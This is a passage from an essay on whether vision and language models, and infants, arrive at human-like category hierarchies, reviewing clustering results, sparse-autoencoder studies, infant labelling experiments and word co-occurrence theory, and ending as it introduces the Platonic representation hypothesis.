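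Researchers use labels to score the clusters. A program pairs each cluster with one human category, choosing the pairing under which the most pictures match their labels. Suppose there are ten pictures of dogs and ten of cats. One cluster holds eight dogs and one cat, and the other holds two dogs and nine cats. The program pairs the first cluster with dogs and the second with cats, so 17 of the 20 pictures match, for a score of 85%.

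| Photographs | Number of categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100, broader groups | 20 | 74.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 70.4% |

The ImageNet result is impressive because guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time and many of the categories are dog breeds. Simpler methods can also work. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that k-means, applied to simplified DINOv2 representations, recovered standard categories of scenes, objects and pets with high accuracy. So at the basic and subordinate levels, a model trained without labels can group pictures largely as people do.

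The two CIFAR-100 rows use the same photographs, yet the score is lower for 20 groups than for 100 categories. If the model's clusters nested like the human categories, it could merge its shark, ray and trout clusters into fish, and the score for the broader groups should be at least as high. Baydar and Akbas explain that some groups contain things that look very different. The "outdoor scenes" group, for example, includes clouds, forests, mountains and the sea. When the researchers used labels to choose each picture's neighbours, accuracy on the 20 groups rose to 97%.

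But the low score is partly due to how CIFAR-100 groups its classes. It puts buses in one group of vehicles and streetcars in another, and no learner should be expected to discover that division. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks broad categories.

The high scores also depend on the researchers telling the program how many categories to find. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need this number or another model's representations. It reached 97.9% on handwritten digits but only 64.1% on small pictures of garments, which are much simpler than ImageNet photographs.

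Accuracy also depends on the clustering method. On 100 of ImageNet's categories, Baydar and Akbas raised it from 79.4% to 93.2% without changing the DINOv2 model. The largest gain, nine points, came from replacing a fixed number of neighbours with all those within a certain distance. This raised the average number of neighbours from 50 to 941, in a set with about 1,285 pictures per category. A distance limit affects how broad the clusters are, so the score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the model's representations.

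*CLUBench* (2026) warns that clustering scores may benefit from category information learned in a model's earlier training. Its examples are models trained with labels or captions, but DINOv2 raises a similar concern because people selected its training photographs partly for their similarity to those in ImageNet.

### How much hierarchy is in the pixels?

Before crediting a trained model with learning a hierarchy, researchers need to know how much of it an untrained network would show. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* by testing whether a category is more similar to its own subcategories than to categories on other branches of the tree.

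For a category u, they find the subcategory that is least similar to it, and use that similarity as a threshold. They then look at the off-branch categories, which are those that lie neither below u nor above it:

violation(u) = 100% × (off-branch categories at least as similar to u as the threshold) / (all off-branch categories)

A made-up example of a hierarchy is a tree with six nodes. "Thing" is at the top, with "animal", "fern" and "truck" below it, and "dog" and "lizard" below "animal".

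| Category | Position relative to "animal" | Similarity to "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Thing | Above | Not counted |
| Dog | Below | 0.9 |
| Lizard | Below | 0.6 |
| Fern | Another branch | 0.7 |
| Truck | Another branch | 0.2 |

Lizard is the least similar subcategory, so its similarity of 0.6 is the threshold. Of the two off-branch categories, fern and truck, only fern exceeds the threshold and violates the hierarchy, so the violation percentage for "animal" is 50%. If training raised lizard's similarity to 0.8, the percentage would fall to 0. "Animal" is the only category in this tree that gets a score, because "thing" has no off-branch categories and the rest have no subcategories.

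Nguyen and colleagues applied the measure to ImageNet's categories, arranged by WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into broader and narrower kinds. They represented each category by the average of its pictures. To stop a few odd subcategories from deciding the result, they replaced the strict minimum with a 95th-percentile threshold. The strict version would give percentages at least as high as these averages:

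| Representation | Violations, real hierarchy | Violations, shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained network | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP | 2.95% | 32.9% |
| Random numbers | 76.0% | 76.3% |

The shuffled hierarchy is a control. A representation unrelated to the real hierarchy should have as many violations with it as with the shuffled one, as the random numbers do. Raw pixels have only about half as many violations with the real hierarchy, and the untrained network is similar. A good part of the hierarchy is therefore present before any learning.

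Training reduced violations of the real hierarchy from 27.9% to 2.95%, and violations of the shuffled one from 56.8% to 32.9%. The gap between them hardly changed, from 28.9 to 30.0 percentage points. But the untrained network had 49% as many violations with the real hierarchy as with the shuffled one, and the trained network had only 9% as many. This ratio is probably the fairer comparison, because violations can't fall below zero and the trained network is already close to that. Judged by the ratio, learning greatly sharpens a hierarchy that is roughly visible in the pixels.

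Nguyen and colleagues leave open why photographs have this structure. Averaging may be part of the reason. When you average hundreds of photographs of sharks, most details cancel out but the blue remains, and the averages for other fish will be blue too. A parent category's average also includes its subcategories' pictures, so it resembles their averages by construction. The shuffled hierarchy controls for this only if each parent's average is recalculated after the shuffle.

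The pixel result suggests that some of the hierarchy is already in the light that reaches a camera, which may support the natural abstraction hypothesis. But ImageNet's makers collected its photographs by searching for WordNet's nouns, so the result may be different for photographs that nobody chose by category. The pixel result also gives another reason to suspect that visual differences explain some of the animacy distinction in two-month-olds.

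CLIP, the trained model, doesn't learn entirely without labels, because it learns from captions. Different people may caption a photograph of a labrador "labrador", "dog" or "animal", and those captions give the model information about which categories belong together. Nguyen and colleagues tested several other models, which had also learned from captions. The most important addition to the comparison would be a model trained only on images, such as DINOv2.

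### Where models and people disagree

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, asked people which of three pictures was the odd one out and compared their answers with those of models. A model's answer was the picture outside the pair with the most similar representations. In some trials, the three pictures came from broadly different categories. In others, all three came from one category, or two came from one category and the third from another.

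The first kind of trial tests the most abstract similarities. Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers work, gives the example of recognising that two things are both large, mostly metal vehicles. Similarly, a dog and a fish look very different but are both animals.

On these trials, a network trained with labels agreed with people 36.1% of the time, barely more than the 33.3% expected from guessing. The self-supervised DINOv2 agreed with people 57.4% of the time, the most of any model tested, while people agreed with one another 61.9% of the time. DINOv2's agreement rate is therefore about 84% of the way from guessing to human agreement, and the label-trained network's is about 10%.

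Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that vision models in general fail to capture the abstract levels of human knowledge, but in their results this is much less true of DINOv2 than of the label-trained network. Labels may even hinder learning these levels, because a network trained to name 1,000 categories gets no reward for placing dogs nearer to fish than to trucks. But when the task was to find the boundary between two categories, models trained with labels or by matching images to captions did better than the rest, scoring between 82% and 94%.

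However, a model can score above the rate at which people agree with one another, because the correct answer is whatever most people chose, which is easier to predict than one person's choice. The researchers fitted a model to human judgements, used it to generate many more judgements about ImageNet pictures, and trained the other models on these. DINOv2's score on the abstract trials then rose from 57.4% to 68.6%, above the rate of human agreement. So DINOv2 had been missing some abstract structure that people share.

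The model that supplied the extra judgements was an existing vision model whose representations the researchers had stretched and rotated to fit people's answers. After this fitting, it matched 61.7% of a separate set of human judgements, close to the estimated maximum of 66.7%. As with a linear probe, the fitting used information that was largely present in the original representations, but before the fitting the model had given other similarities more weight.

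The label-trained network mistakenly placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they shared a texture, colour or background. After training on human judgements, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar mistake in SigLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They averaged SigLIP's embeddings of the pictures in each of CIFAR-10's ten categories, then joined the most similar categories step by step. This grouped birds with deer, although the other choices included cats, dogs and horses, possibly because people photograph both birds and deer outdoors among plants. Neither example comes from a model trained on images alone, but both show that labels and captions don't guarantee a human hierarchy among images.

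Some infant studies also show a different order of difficulty. When infants handle toys, they separate animals from vehicles months before they separate dogs from cats. Models that learn from photographs recover many basic-level categories well but find abstract similarities harder. The theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts that a network will learn broad distinctions first, but their example network received properties such as "moves", which dogs and fish share but a photograph doesn't show. The adults in the odd-one-out task also knew the word "animal" and many facts about animals that no photograph shows, so models may be missing something that people learn from other sources.

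### Looking for hierarchies with sparse autoencoders

Averaging and clustering both start from categories or numbers that a person chose. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of categories. It breaks a model's representations into many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. If the model contains a hierarchy, the autoencoder might find a feature for tennis and narrower features for tennis rackets and serves.

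In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six types of sparse autoencoder on representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the image-processing part of Gemma 4. For most types, they built the hierarchy based on which features were active together. For example, if "tennis" is nearly always active when "racket" is, but not the reverse, "tennis" is probably the broader feature.

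They then checked whether the hierarchy made sense. A broader feature should respond to more varied pictures than the narrower ones below it, and those narrower features should resemble one another. The broader feature should also be active in every picture where a narrower one is. If the narrower feature "racket" is active in 100 pictures and the broader feature "tennis" is active in only 60 of them, the pair scores 0.6 out of an ideal 1.

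Ordinary sparse autoencoders found sensible groups. About a third of their features belonged to a hierarchy, which was mostly two levels deep. Only one type of autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the representation with several limits on the number of active features, regularly produced more levels. Another type had a two-level hierarchy built into its design, but its groups had little meaning. In many of them, the supposedly narrower features were as broad as the ones above them or had no clear interpretation.

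A common problem was absorption, in which a narrow feature also encodes what a broader one normally would. An autoencoder can activate only a few features per picture. If its labrador feature also encodes that the animal is a dog, it can use one fewer feature by leaving the dog feature off. The hierarchy then appears to have a gap, although the original model may still represent labradors as dogs. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder version, in which the broader feature stays active but weakens as the narrow one strengthens.

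The main patterns were similar for all three vision models, including DINOv2. The researchers think this suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from how people train sparse autoencoders. So the shallow hierarchies don't show that DINOv2's own hierarchy has only two levels.

In CLIP, one feature for birds had narrower features for chickens, which in turn included roosters, hens and eggs. The same group contained angels, probably because they have wings and feathers. Another group joined swimming pools and fishing ponds to billiard tables. These look nothing alike, but English speakers use "pool" for both a swimming pool and a kind of billiards, and CLIP had learned from captions. Images alone would not produce that category, so this is a clear case of a human category entering a vision model through language.

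### The people behind unlabeled photographs

Even models trained without any text learn from pictures that people made. Lao (2026) argues in the position paper *Position* that unlabeled data still contains human supervision. Photographers choose what to photograph, usually put it in the middle, and choose a familiar angle. An image search for "tiger" returns mostly standard poses, and one for "cup" often shows the handle on the right. Dataset makers then decide which photographs to keep.

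Contrastive learning relies on these habits when it treats two crops of one photograph as a matching pair. If a dog fills most of the picture, one crop may show its head and the other its back legs, and the network learns that these go together. In a photograph of a kitchen, one crop may show a fridge and the other a chair, and the same training step trains the network to ignore the difference between them.

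*Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) tested what networks gain from learning to match crops of the same photograph. They learned to recognise partly hidden objects, thanks to heavy cropping and to datasets in which most photographs show one main object. But they were worse than label-trained networks at treating an object as the same from different viewpoints, and at treating different members of a category alike. This is expected, because crops of a single photograph of a dog never show the dog from another side or a different dog. The researchers suggest using video, where the view of an object changes naturally.

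Lao compares DINO models trained on different amounts and types of data. Adding photographs centred on objects raised their ImageNet scores, while adding more generic data lowered them. This supports the claim that framing matters, but ImageNet also consists mostly of photographs centred on objects. Models trained on other scenes may score worse because the test pictures are unlike their training data, and they may still have formed good categories of other things.

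Aiming the crops at objects gives clearer evidence, because the photographs stay the same. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that such crops gave better results than random crops of the whole scene, both in classification and in finding objects, on several datasets. If ensuring that both crops contain an object improves a network, then some of its success with ordinary photographs probably comes from photographers framing objects so that random crops tend to include them.

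Researchers also choose how to alter the images. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), they designed the standard combination of cropping and colour changes to perform well on ImageNet. It helps with many classification tasks but not with all other kinds of task. Lao notes that flipping a picture from left to right is harmless for cats but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

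*You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) shows that cropping alone, without changes to colour or size, is enough to train strong models. A network can therefore learn useful categories without designers training it to ignore colour, which is one of the most direct ways they could have built human categories into a model.

Cropping still treats two parts of a photograph as belonging together, and whether they do depends on how the photographer framed it. When the alterations involve fewer choices, the results depend more on the data. The headcam networks are the best available check on the data's influence. Probes found many categories in these networks, although nobody had framed or selected the training images by category.

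Some networks learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture. This task doesn't use matching views, so it requires no decision about which differences to ignore. According to earlier work summarised in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), networks trained this way put more emphasis on local details and texture, while DINO and its successors organise images by category. Training on enough photographs therefore doesn't automatically produce the categories.

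Successes should be counted with care because studies often start from the same few models. Lao examined 287 papers from a leading computer vision conference whose titles call their work "unsupervised", and found that they increasingly build on models someone else had already trained. A few families of models, including DINO and CLIP, account for much of this. The two clustering studies described above both start from DINOv2, so their agreement shows little about what a different learner would find.

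### Are infants' views any more neutral?

One could reply that no learner starts without assumptions or receives a random sample of the world. Lao accepts this about machines and argues only that researchers should state the assumptions they rely on. It is also true of infants, who have evolved eyes that detect only some kinds of light and a preference for faces and for things that move like animals. Older infants turn towards what interests them and bring toys close to their faces, so that one object fills the view much as it does in a photograph. Parents choose the toys and picture books. It seems unfair to disqualify a model because photographers framed its training images while overlooking these influences on infants.

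The reply is right that the contrast is one of degree, but it matters whether the selection already uses the category the learner is supposed to discover. The people who built ImageNet searched for photographs of labradors and poodles by name. An infant's preference for moving things may help it learn the animacy distinction, but it doesn't sort dogs into breeds or separate cups from bowls. Parents' choices are closer to ImageNet's, since a box of toy animals is already grouped by a human category. A two-month-old has had little contact with such toys, so curated examples are a less likely explanation for its categories than for a toddler's.

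Infants and models can also agree because their views were selected in similar ways. Both photographers and infants favour faces, animals and single objects at close range. An infant and a model may both separate animals from furniture partly because both received unusually clear views of animals. Lao points out that some assumptions don't come from people's habits, such as that parts which move together belong to one object. A network could use that assumption to find objects in video from a camera fixed to a wall or a tree, where nobody chooses what to look at. If its clusters still matched human categories, photographers' choices could not explain the match.

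## What language adds

A network trained on unlabeled video might find the category of animals, but it would have more trouble with furniture. A bookcase, a footstool and a bed look little alike, yet English speakers call all three furniture. Learners who can't find such a category by looking may learn it from people who use the word.

### The same objects under different names

Artefacts show most clearly what language can add. Knives, wrenches, toothbrushes and pens are similar in shape and length, as *The nature of label-induced categories* points out, but people treat them as four kinds of thing because they use them differently. Hearing four names can alert a child that these are different kinds before the child knows what any of them is for.

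Languages also divide the same objects differently. English separates seats for one person (chair) from seats for several (sofa). Chinese separates hard seats (yizi) from upholstered ones (shafa), however many people they hold. An upholstered armchair is therefore a chair in English but a shafa in Chinese. Someone who only looked at seats could reasonably adopt either division, so a child who adopts the local one has probably learned it from other speakers.

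In 1999, the psychologist Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name 60 household containers and to judge which were alike. The names differed a good deal. For instance, not everything English speakers call a bottle is a *botella* in Spanish. But the three groups agreed much more about which containers were similar, so speaking different languages hadn't made them see the containers very differently.

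The variation in names also has limits. Malt et al. (2014) report that containers that clustered together in similarity tended to share a name in each language, so languages have the most room to differ on containers that fall between clusters. Across languages, names for ways of moving tend to follow the mechanical difference between walking and running, and names for body parts tend to follow the places where the body divides. Colour is harder to explain because wavelengths vary continuously, yet languages still tend to divide them in similar ways. That agreement may come more from human eyes and brains than from divisions in the world itself.

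Speakers of different languages also share some very broad categories. When 64 adults who spoke English, Japanese, Mandarin or Hmong rated how alike 39 pictured objects were, all four language groups separated natural kinds from artefacts.

However, shared names can make people's categories more alike. *Mind Melds* reports that people's representations of a set of items became more similar after they learned names for them, although the experiments used only two categories. There is therefore a strong case that language helps set the boundaries between chairs and sofas or bottles and jars. The case is much weaker for "animal" or "dog", because members of those categories have so much else in common.

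### One name or two

Experiments with infants can test whether a name changes a category as it forms. *Labelling and Categorization* (Floris, 2024) examines in detail one such experiment, which Plunkett, Hu and Cohen ran with ten-month-olds in 2008. The infants saw drawings of made-up animals that differed in leg length, neck length, tail thickness and the gap between the ears. The drawings fell into two groups, one with long necks and short legs and the other with short necks and long legs.

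Each infant then saw an average animal, halfway between the groups, beside an extreme one. If the infant had formed two categories, the average animal would look new because it fell between them. If the infant had formed a single category, the average animal would look typical and the extreme one would look new.

| What infants heard with the drawings | Looked longer at | Categories formed |
|---|---|---|
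| Nothing | Average animal | Two |
| A different name for each group | Average animal | Two |
| Two names assigned at random | Neither | None |
| One name for every animal | Extreme animal | One |

Infants thus grouped objects together when they heard a single name for them, but separated them into two groups when they heard nothing. Althaus and Westermann (2015) found the opposite effect with drawings that gradually blended one animal into another. Ten-month-olds treated the drawings as one category when they heard nothing, but as two when they heard a different name for each half of the range. They did not form two categories when they heard sounds that weren't speech.

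Names can therefore shift infants' category boundaries within minutes, at an age when most infants have not yet said their first word. But the researchers designed both sets of drawings to be easy to group in more than one way, and the infants also formed categories in silence. Neither experiment tests whether a shared name could lead infants to group things as different as a cat and a truck. Floris adds that looking time is only a relative measure. An infant who looks longer at the extreme animal than at the average one finds it newer, but may still count it as a member of the category.

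It is less clear whether names help infants form a category in the first place. Althaus and Westermann point out that several earlier studies had no silent condition, so those studies can't show that names help more than looking alone. Robinson and Sloutsky compared names with silence and found that names made it harder for 8- and 12-month-olds to learn a visual category. In *Categorization in infancy*, infants formed a new category with or without names, but they attended to what the members had in common when they heard names and to what varied between the members when they didn't.

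Eye-tracking supports that difference. Althaus and Mareschal (2014), in *Labels Direct Infants’ Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*, found that 12-month-olds formed a category if they heard speech, whether or not it named the objects, while 8-month-olds didn't form one in either case. Infants' gaze quickly settled on the part that successive objects had in common only if they heard names. A name therefore seems to work as a hint that the objects share something, which the infant still has to find.

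One well-known result from adults now looks doubtful. In 2007, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland reported that people learned categories faster when those categories had names, even though the names were redundant. Kaicher and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and did not find the advantage, according to FORRT's *Language is not Just for Talking*, an entry in a database of replications.

### Two names out of six

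Even attentive parents name only a small fraction of what a child sees. In *A little labeling goes a long way* (2018), LaTourrette and Waxman therefore tested whether a few names are enough. They showed two-year-olds six imaginary animals from one new category, which varied in colour, shape and proportions along a continuum between two colourful creatures. The children then saw a new animal from the middle of the continuum beside one from another category.

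Children who heard no names showed no sign of having formed the category, while those who heard all six animals called by the same name succeeded. Children who heard the name for only the first two animals did just as well, but those who heard it for only the last two failed.

This combination of a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones is semi-supervised learning, which engineers also use when labels are scarce. The learner forms a rough category from the first two animals, then extends it to the unnamed ones. The order matters because children apparently didn't reorganise the animals they had already seen.

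The effect was moderate. *Sparse labels, no problems* (LaTourrette and Waxman, 2022) reports that the children who had heard the first two names spent 59% of their looking time on the animal from the other category (n = 24, 95% confidence interval about 53% to 65%). In the 2022 study, the researchers mixed three unnamed artefacts in with the animals, and a new group of 24 averaged 58%. However, these children averaged 66% for one of the two categories used and 52% for the other, so they may have learned only one of them. Another group learned two new categories at once from two named members of each.

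Three-month-olds can form categories by looking in silence, so the failure without names doesn't mean that two-year-olds can't. This category was unusually varied, and the children saw each animal for only a few seconds. They were 24 to 30 months old and already knew many words, so they may have learned from experience that things with the same name are usually the same kind of thing. A preverbal infant would have had less chance to learn this.

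The order effect is a problem for Wentworth and Lorell, who argue that children learn words from a few examples because they have already sorted the world into clusters. Children who heard the names last had four animals to cluster before hearing any names, yet they failed. But they had only a few seconds to look, whereas Wentworth and Lorell assume months of experience. Another experiment, with 12-month-olds, fits their argument better. Eighteen infants heard a new word for a visual category they already had, and after a single naming they readily extended it to members they had never seen. Another 18 struggled when the category was unfamiliar. Infants thus seem to learn names easily for categories they already have, and names can also help a child start a difficult new one.

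### Speech at three and four months

Speech affects categorisation long before infants understand many words. In 2010, Ferry, Hespos and Waxman tested 46 infants aged three to four months, who saw members of a category while hearing either a naming phrase or a series of tones. Only those who heard speech then distinguished a new member from something outside the category.

Such young infants can't have learned much from the names. *Birdsong fails to support object categorization in human infants* describes earlier work in which the calls of blue-eyed black lemurs helped three- and four-month-olds categorise objects as much as hearing their native language did. Birdsong did not help. A lemur's call carries no information about which objects people group together, so infants this young must still get the category from the pictures, and the sound must help in some other way, perhaps by making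 them more attentive.

The effect soon becomes more selective. *Speech Facilitates the Categorization of Motions in 9-Month-Old Infants* reports that lemur calls help infants categorise at four months but not at five. However, it also cites Roberts and Jacob, who found that music helped 14- to 15-month-olds categorise as well as speech did. Their infants had more time with the pictures, and music is more interesting than a plain tone. Some of the apparent advantage of speech may therefore come from comparing it with a dull or distracting sound.

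### Learning which features matter

Older children get more from a name. A young child shown a carrot, a tomato and a rabbit may put the carrot with the rabbit, because rabbits eat carrots. If an adult calls the carrot "a dax" and asks for another dax, the child chooses the tomato. The child has never heard "dax" before, but has learned that names usually refer to kinds of things.

*The emergence of abstract ideas* (Colunga and Smith, 2003) explains how a child could learn such a rule from ordinary words. Many early nouns for solid things, such as "ball" and "cup", refer to things with the same shape, while many nouns for non-solid things refer to things made of the same material. A child who has learned enough of these nouns can generalise and expect a new name for a solid object to refer to things with the same shape. Two-year-olds do expect this, but younger children who know few words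 don't.

To test whether simple associations are enough, Colunga and Smith trained a small network on nouns modelled on the first 300 that English-speaking children typically learn. Each time the network received "ball", it received the same pattern for shape but a new random pattern for material. For most non-solids, the material stayed the same and the shape changed. The researchers then gave the network new shapes and materials. It represented solids as alike if they shared a shape, and non-solids as alike if they shared a material.

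The network also led to the less obvious prediction that a learner who generalises from early nouns should not extend a name from a solid thing to a non-solid one, or vice versa. Almost no early noun covers both ("egg" is the exception). Colunga and Smith showed children aged 30 to 36 months a solid U-shaped object called a "Teema". The children extended the name to other solid things of the same shape, but not to the same shape made of something like shaving cream.

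This is one answer to Watanabe's point that no grouping is natural until some properties count for more than others. Children can learn some of those weights from words. But the network's designers gave it separate inputs for shape, material and solidity, so it learned when each property matters without having to discover the properties themselves. The regularities it learned may also come partly from the world rather than from language. For example, balls have to be round to roll.

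### How word counts produce a hierarchy

A language model learns only from words, so it shows what language can supply on its own. The simplest language models learn from co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. Word2vec, a method from 2013, uses co-occurrence to give each word a list of numbers, so that words that appear near similar words get similar lists.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show how such counts can produce a hierarchy. They score each pair of words as

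score = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear close together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. Two words that appear together as often as chance predicts score 0. If they appear together three times as often, they score (3 − 1)/[½(3 + 1)], or 1. The highest possible score is 2.

Suppose "flower" and "tree" appear together three times as often as chance predicts, and so do "bird" and "fish". Every other pair appears together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts. The scores are below, with each word's score with itself set to 2 for simplicity.

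| | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tree | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bird | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |

Word2vec in effect searches such a table for the strongest contrasts. We can measure the contrast between plants and animals by giving flower and tree a weight of +1, and bird and fish a weight of −1. Multiplying the top row by these weights and adding the results gives 2 + 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.2. The other rows give 2.2 or −2.2. These results are the original weights multiplied by 2.2, so the contrast has a strength of 2.2. (The contrast is an eigenvector of the table, and its strength is the eigenvalue.) The contrast between flower and tree has a strength of 2 − 1 = 1, as does the one between bird and fish. Giving all four words a weight of +1 measures what they have in common, which is strongest, at 3.8.

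The broad contrast is stronger than the fine ones by 1.2, twice the difference between 1 and 0.4, so it will be stronger whenever words on the same branch appear together more than words on different branches do. If word2vec could represent only two contrasts, it would give "flower" and "tree" identical lists and separate both from "bird" and "fish". If it could represent more, it could also distinguish "flower" from "tree". Saxe and colleagues derived the same progression from broad to fine, but this version doesn't need a table of properties such as "moves" or "has roots".

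Nava and Wyart proved that the order holds for larger trees in which every branch divides in two, as long as the score is always positive and falls with each step along the tree. In real text, the average score falls with distance in WordNet. On the curve they fitted, each step multiplies the score by about 0.29. At that rate, two words with the same parent, such as "bird" and "fish", appear together only about 18% more often than by chance, and "bird" and "flower" about 1% more often. The hierarchy therefore depends on small differences that become reliable over a great deal of text.

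The researchers then compared the predicted contrasts with those in word2vec and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, using many samples of 15 words from WordNet. For Gemma, they used the lists of numbers with which it scores each possible next word. Both models matched the theory far better than after the researchers shuffled the words. The match shows that the human hierarchy is present, but the researchers used WordNet to choose both the words in each sample and the tree to look for. They also left out words with more than one sense among their candidates. Someone who had never seen WordNet might find other, equally strong contrasts in the same text.

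### From Elman's sentences to one child's

Jeffrey Elman showed in 1990, long before large language models, that learning to predict words can produce word categories. He trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences. When he clustered the words by the network's internal activity, nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. But he had used categories like these to generate the sentences, so the network recovered distinctions that were already in its training data.

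In *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with natural speech. They used what adults said to Sam, one of the children in the SAYCam recordings, at 6 to 25 months of age. The training set had about 225,000 words in 33,737 utterances, which is very little for a language model. The main network learned to predict each word from the words before it in the utterance.

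The network's word representations formed clusters for animals, clothing and several other categories. They also separated animate from inanimate nouns, although that division closely followed the narrower categories. Words that fit the same gaps in sentences end up with similar representations. For example, when the researchers removed one of the animals from "there's a kitty looking at a mouse", the network's five most likely words were "kitty", "mouse", "doggy", "door" and "dog".

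The clusters are easy to see in the researchers' plots, but the plots contain only 48 common nouns, six from each of eight categories the researchers chose. They left out ambiguous words, which makes the clusters look cleaner than they would with Sam's whole vocabulary. "Milk", "farm" and "cow" also ended up close together, and Wang and colleagues traced this to a picture book about a farm that a parent had read aloud. The three words belong to the same scene but are not the same kind of thing, so co-occurrence does not always produce categories in the usual sense.

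Adding Sam's video improved the network's predictions slightly but didn't fundamentally change its word representations. Most of the category structure was therefore available from the adults' words alone.

### What larger models share with people

Kiho Park and colleagues looked for a more exact kind of hierarchy in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave each WordNet concept a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. They predicted that the step from a broad concept to a narrower one would be at right angles to the broad concept's arrow.

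Suppose a model represents "animal" as (2, 0), "bird" as (2, 1) and "fish" as (2, −1). The step from "animal" to "bird" is (0, 1), which is at right angles to (2, 0). Changing "bird" to "fish" changes only the second number, so the result is just as much an animal as before. Park and colleagues found approximately this pattern in Gemma and argued that it lets a model change one concept without disturbing others.

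Nava and Wyart found nearly the same angles in vectors they calculated from their co-occurrence curve alone, so a model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to show this pattern. Park and colleagues also built each concept's vector from words that WordNet lists under it, so their result, like that of a linear probe, shows only that a human category is available in the model.

Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) came closer to a clustering test in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was. They applied k-means to the models' word vectors, with as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured how far the clusters agreed with the human ones after allowing for chance. The models recovered the broad categories well above chance. Size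 wasn't decisive, since BERT, an older model, did as well as some far larger ones.

The models grouped items into roughly the same categories as people, but did much worse at capturing which members of a category people consider typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so in a model that matched human judgements, the vector for "bird" should be closer to the vector for "robin" than to the one for "penguin". Across the items, closeness to the category's name was at best weakly related to human typicality judgements.

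Part of the mismatch with human ratings may come from measuring each item's distance to the category's name. Writers rarely mention that a robin is a bird, because readers know it, but they may well explain that a penguin is one. The distance from an item to the average member of its category might fit human ratings better. The researchers also used vectors for isolated words, whereas large models mostly process words in context.

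Shani and colleagues found that the models' clusters scored better than human categories on a measure that rewards compact summaries, and concluded that models compress information more aggressively than people do. This is hard to interpret because k-means favours compact clusters by design, while people formed their categories for many purposes other than summarising a model's vectors.

Image models did well on dog breeds but less well on abstract similarities, such as the one between a dog and a fish. Text makes these similarities easier to find, because people call both dogs and fish "animals".

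### Transmission or discovery?

That advantage is also the main objection to evidence from text, because the people who wrote the text already had the categories and used them in phrases such as "chairs and other furniture". When a model groups these words as people do, the simplest explanation is that it has learned the writers' categories. Even Sam's farm cluster began with an author who put cows and milk in one book, and CLIP's group of swimming pools and billiard tables began with the English word "pool".

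Text will contain the category of animals whether people got it from the world, evolution or custom, so a text-trained model that recovers the category can't help us choose between these explanations. It does show that a general-purpose learner can acquire many human categories from language alone. The fourth explanation, that names spread categories between speakers, requires this to be possible.

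Defenders can reply that text also records facts about the world that no writer set out to classify. Nava and Wyart cite related work in which the representations of cities form a map and the representations of months form a circle. Few sentences give a city's latitude and longitude. The map emerges because nearby cities have more in common, so people mention them alongside similar words.

The reply is correct, but the months show how hard it is to separate the structure of the world from human convention. The circle reflects the real cycle of the seasons, while the division into twelve is a convention, and the model learns both from the same sentences. The two are even harder to separate for "animal", because birds and fish share ways of living and people also have a word that covers them. I therefore think the objection holds against most of the present evidence. Text-trained models recover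 human categories, but nobody has shown that they would do so if writers hadn't named them.

Researchers could separate the influence of language from that of the world's structure by building an artificial world in which the two disagree. Suppose a program simulates 200 creatures, each with its own proper name. Half of them swim, eat waterweed and sleep at night, and half fly, eat seeds and sleep by day. Half of each group is striped and half is plain. The program reports what each creature does in a language that has one noun for striped creatures and another for plain ones, but no nouns for swimmers or fliers.

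Researchers would train a language model on these reports and sort its representations of the proper names into two clusters. If the clusters followed behaviour, the model would have found a division in the world that has no name in its language. If they followed stripes, the two nouns would have affected the clusters more than the behaviour did. The researchers could vary how often the nouns appear to measure how much naming it takes to switch the clusters from behaviour to stripes.

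Even this text would contain human categories, because "swim" and "fly" already divide up ways of moving. The researchers could replace these verbs with reports of position and speed, and check whether the same two groups appeared. The more words they replaced this way, the more closely the test would resemble learning directly from the world.

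## Do different models find the same categories?

A single model may recover human categories through an accident of its training. If many models with different architectures, data and training tasks find the same categories, the cause is probably something they share. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they find the same categories because they all learn from the same world.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

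In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that an ideal reality lies behind the things we perceive.

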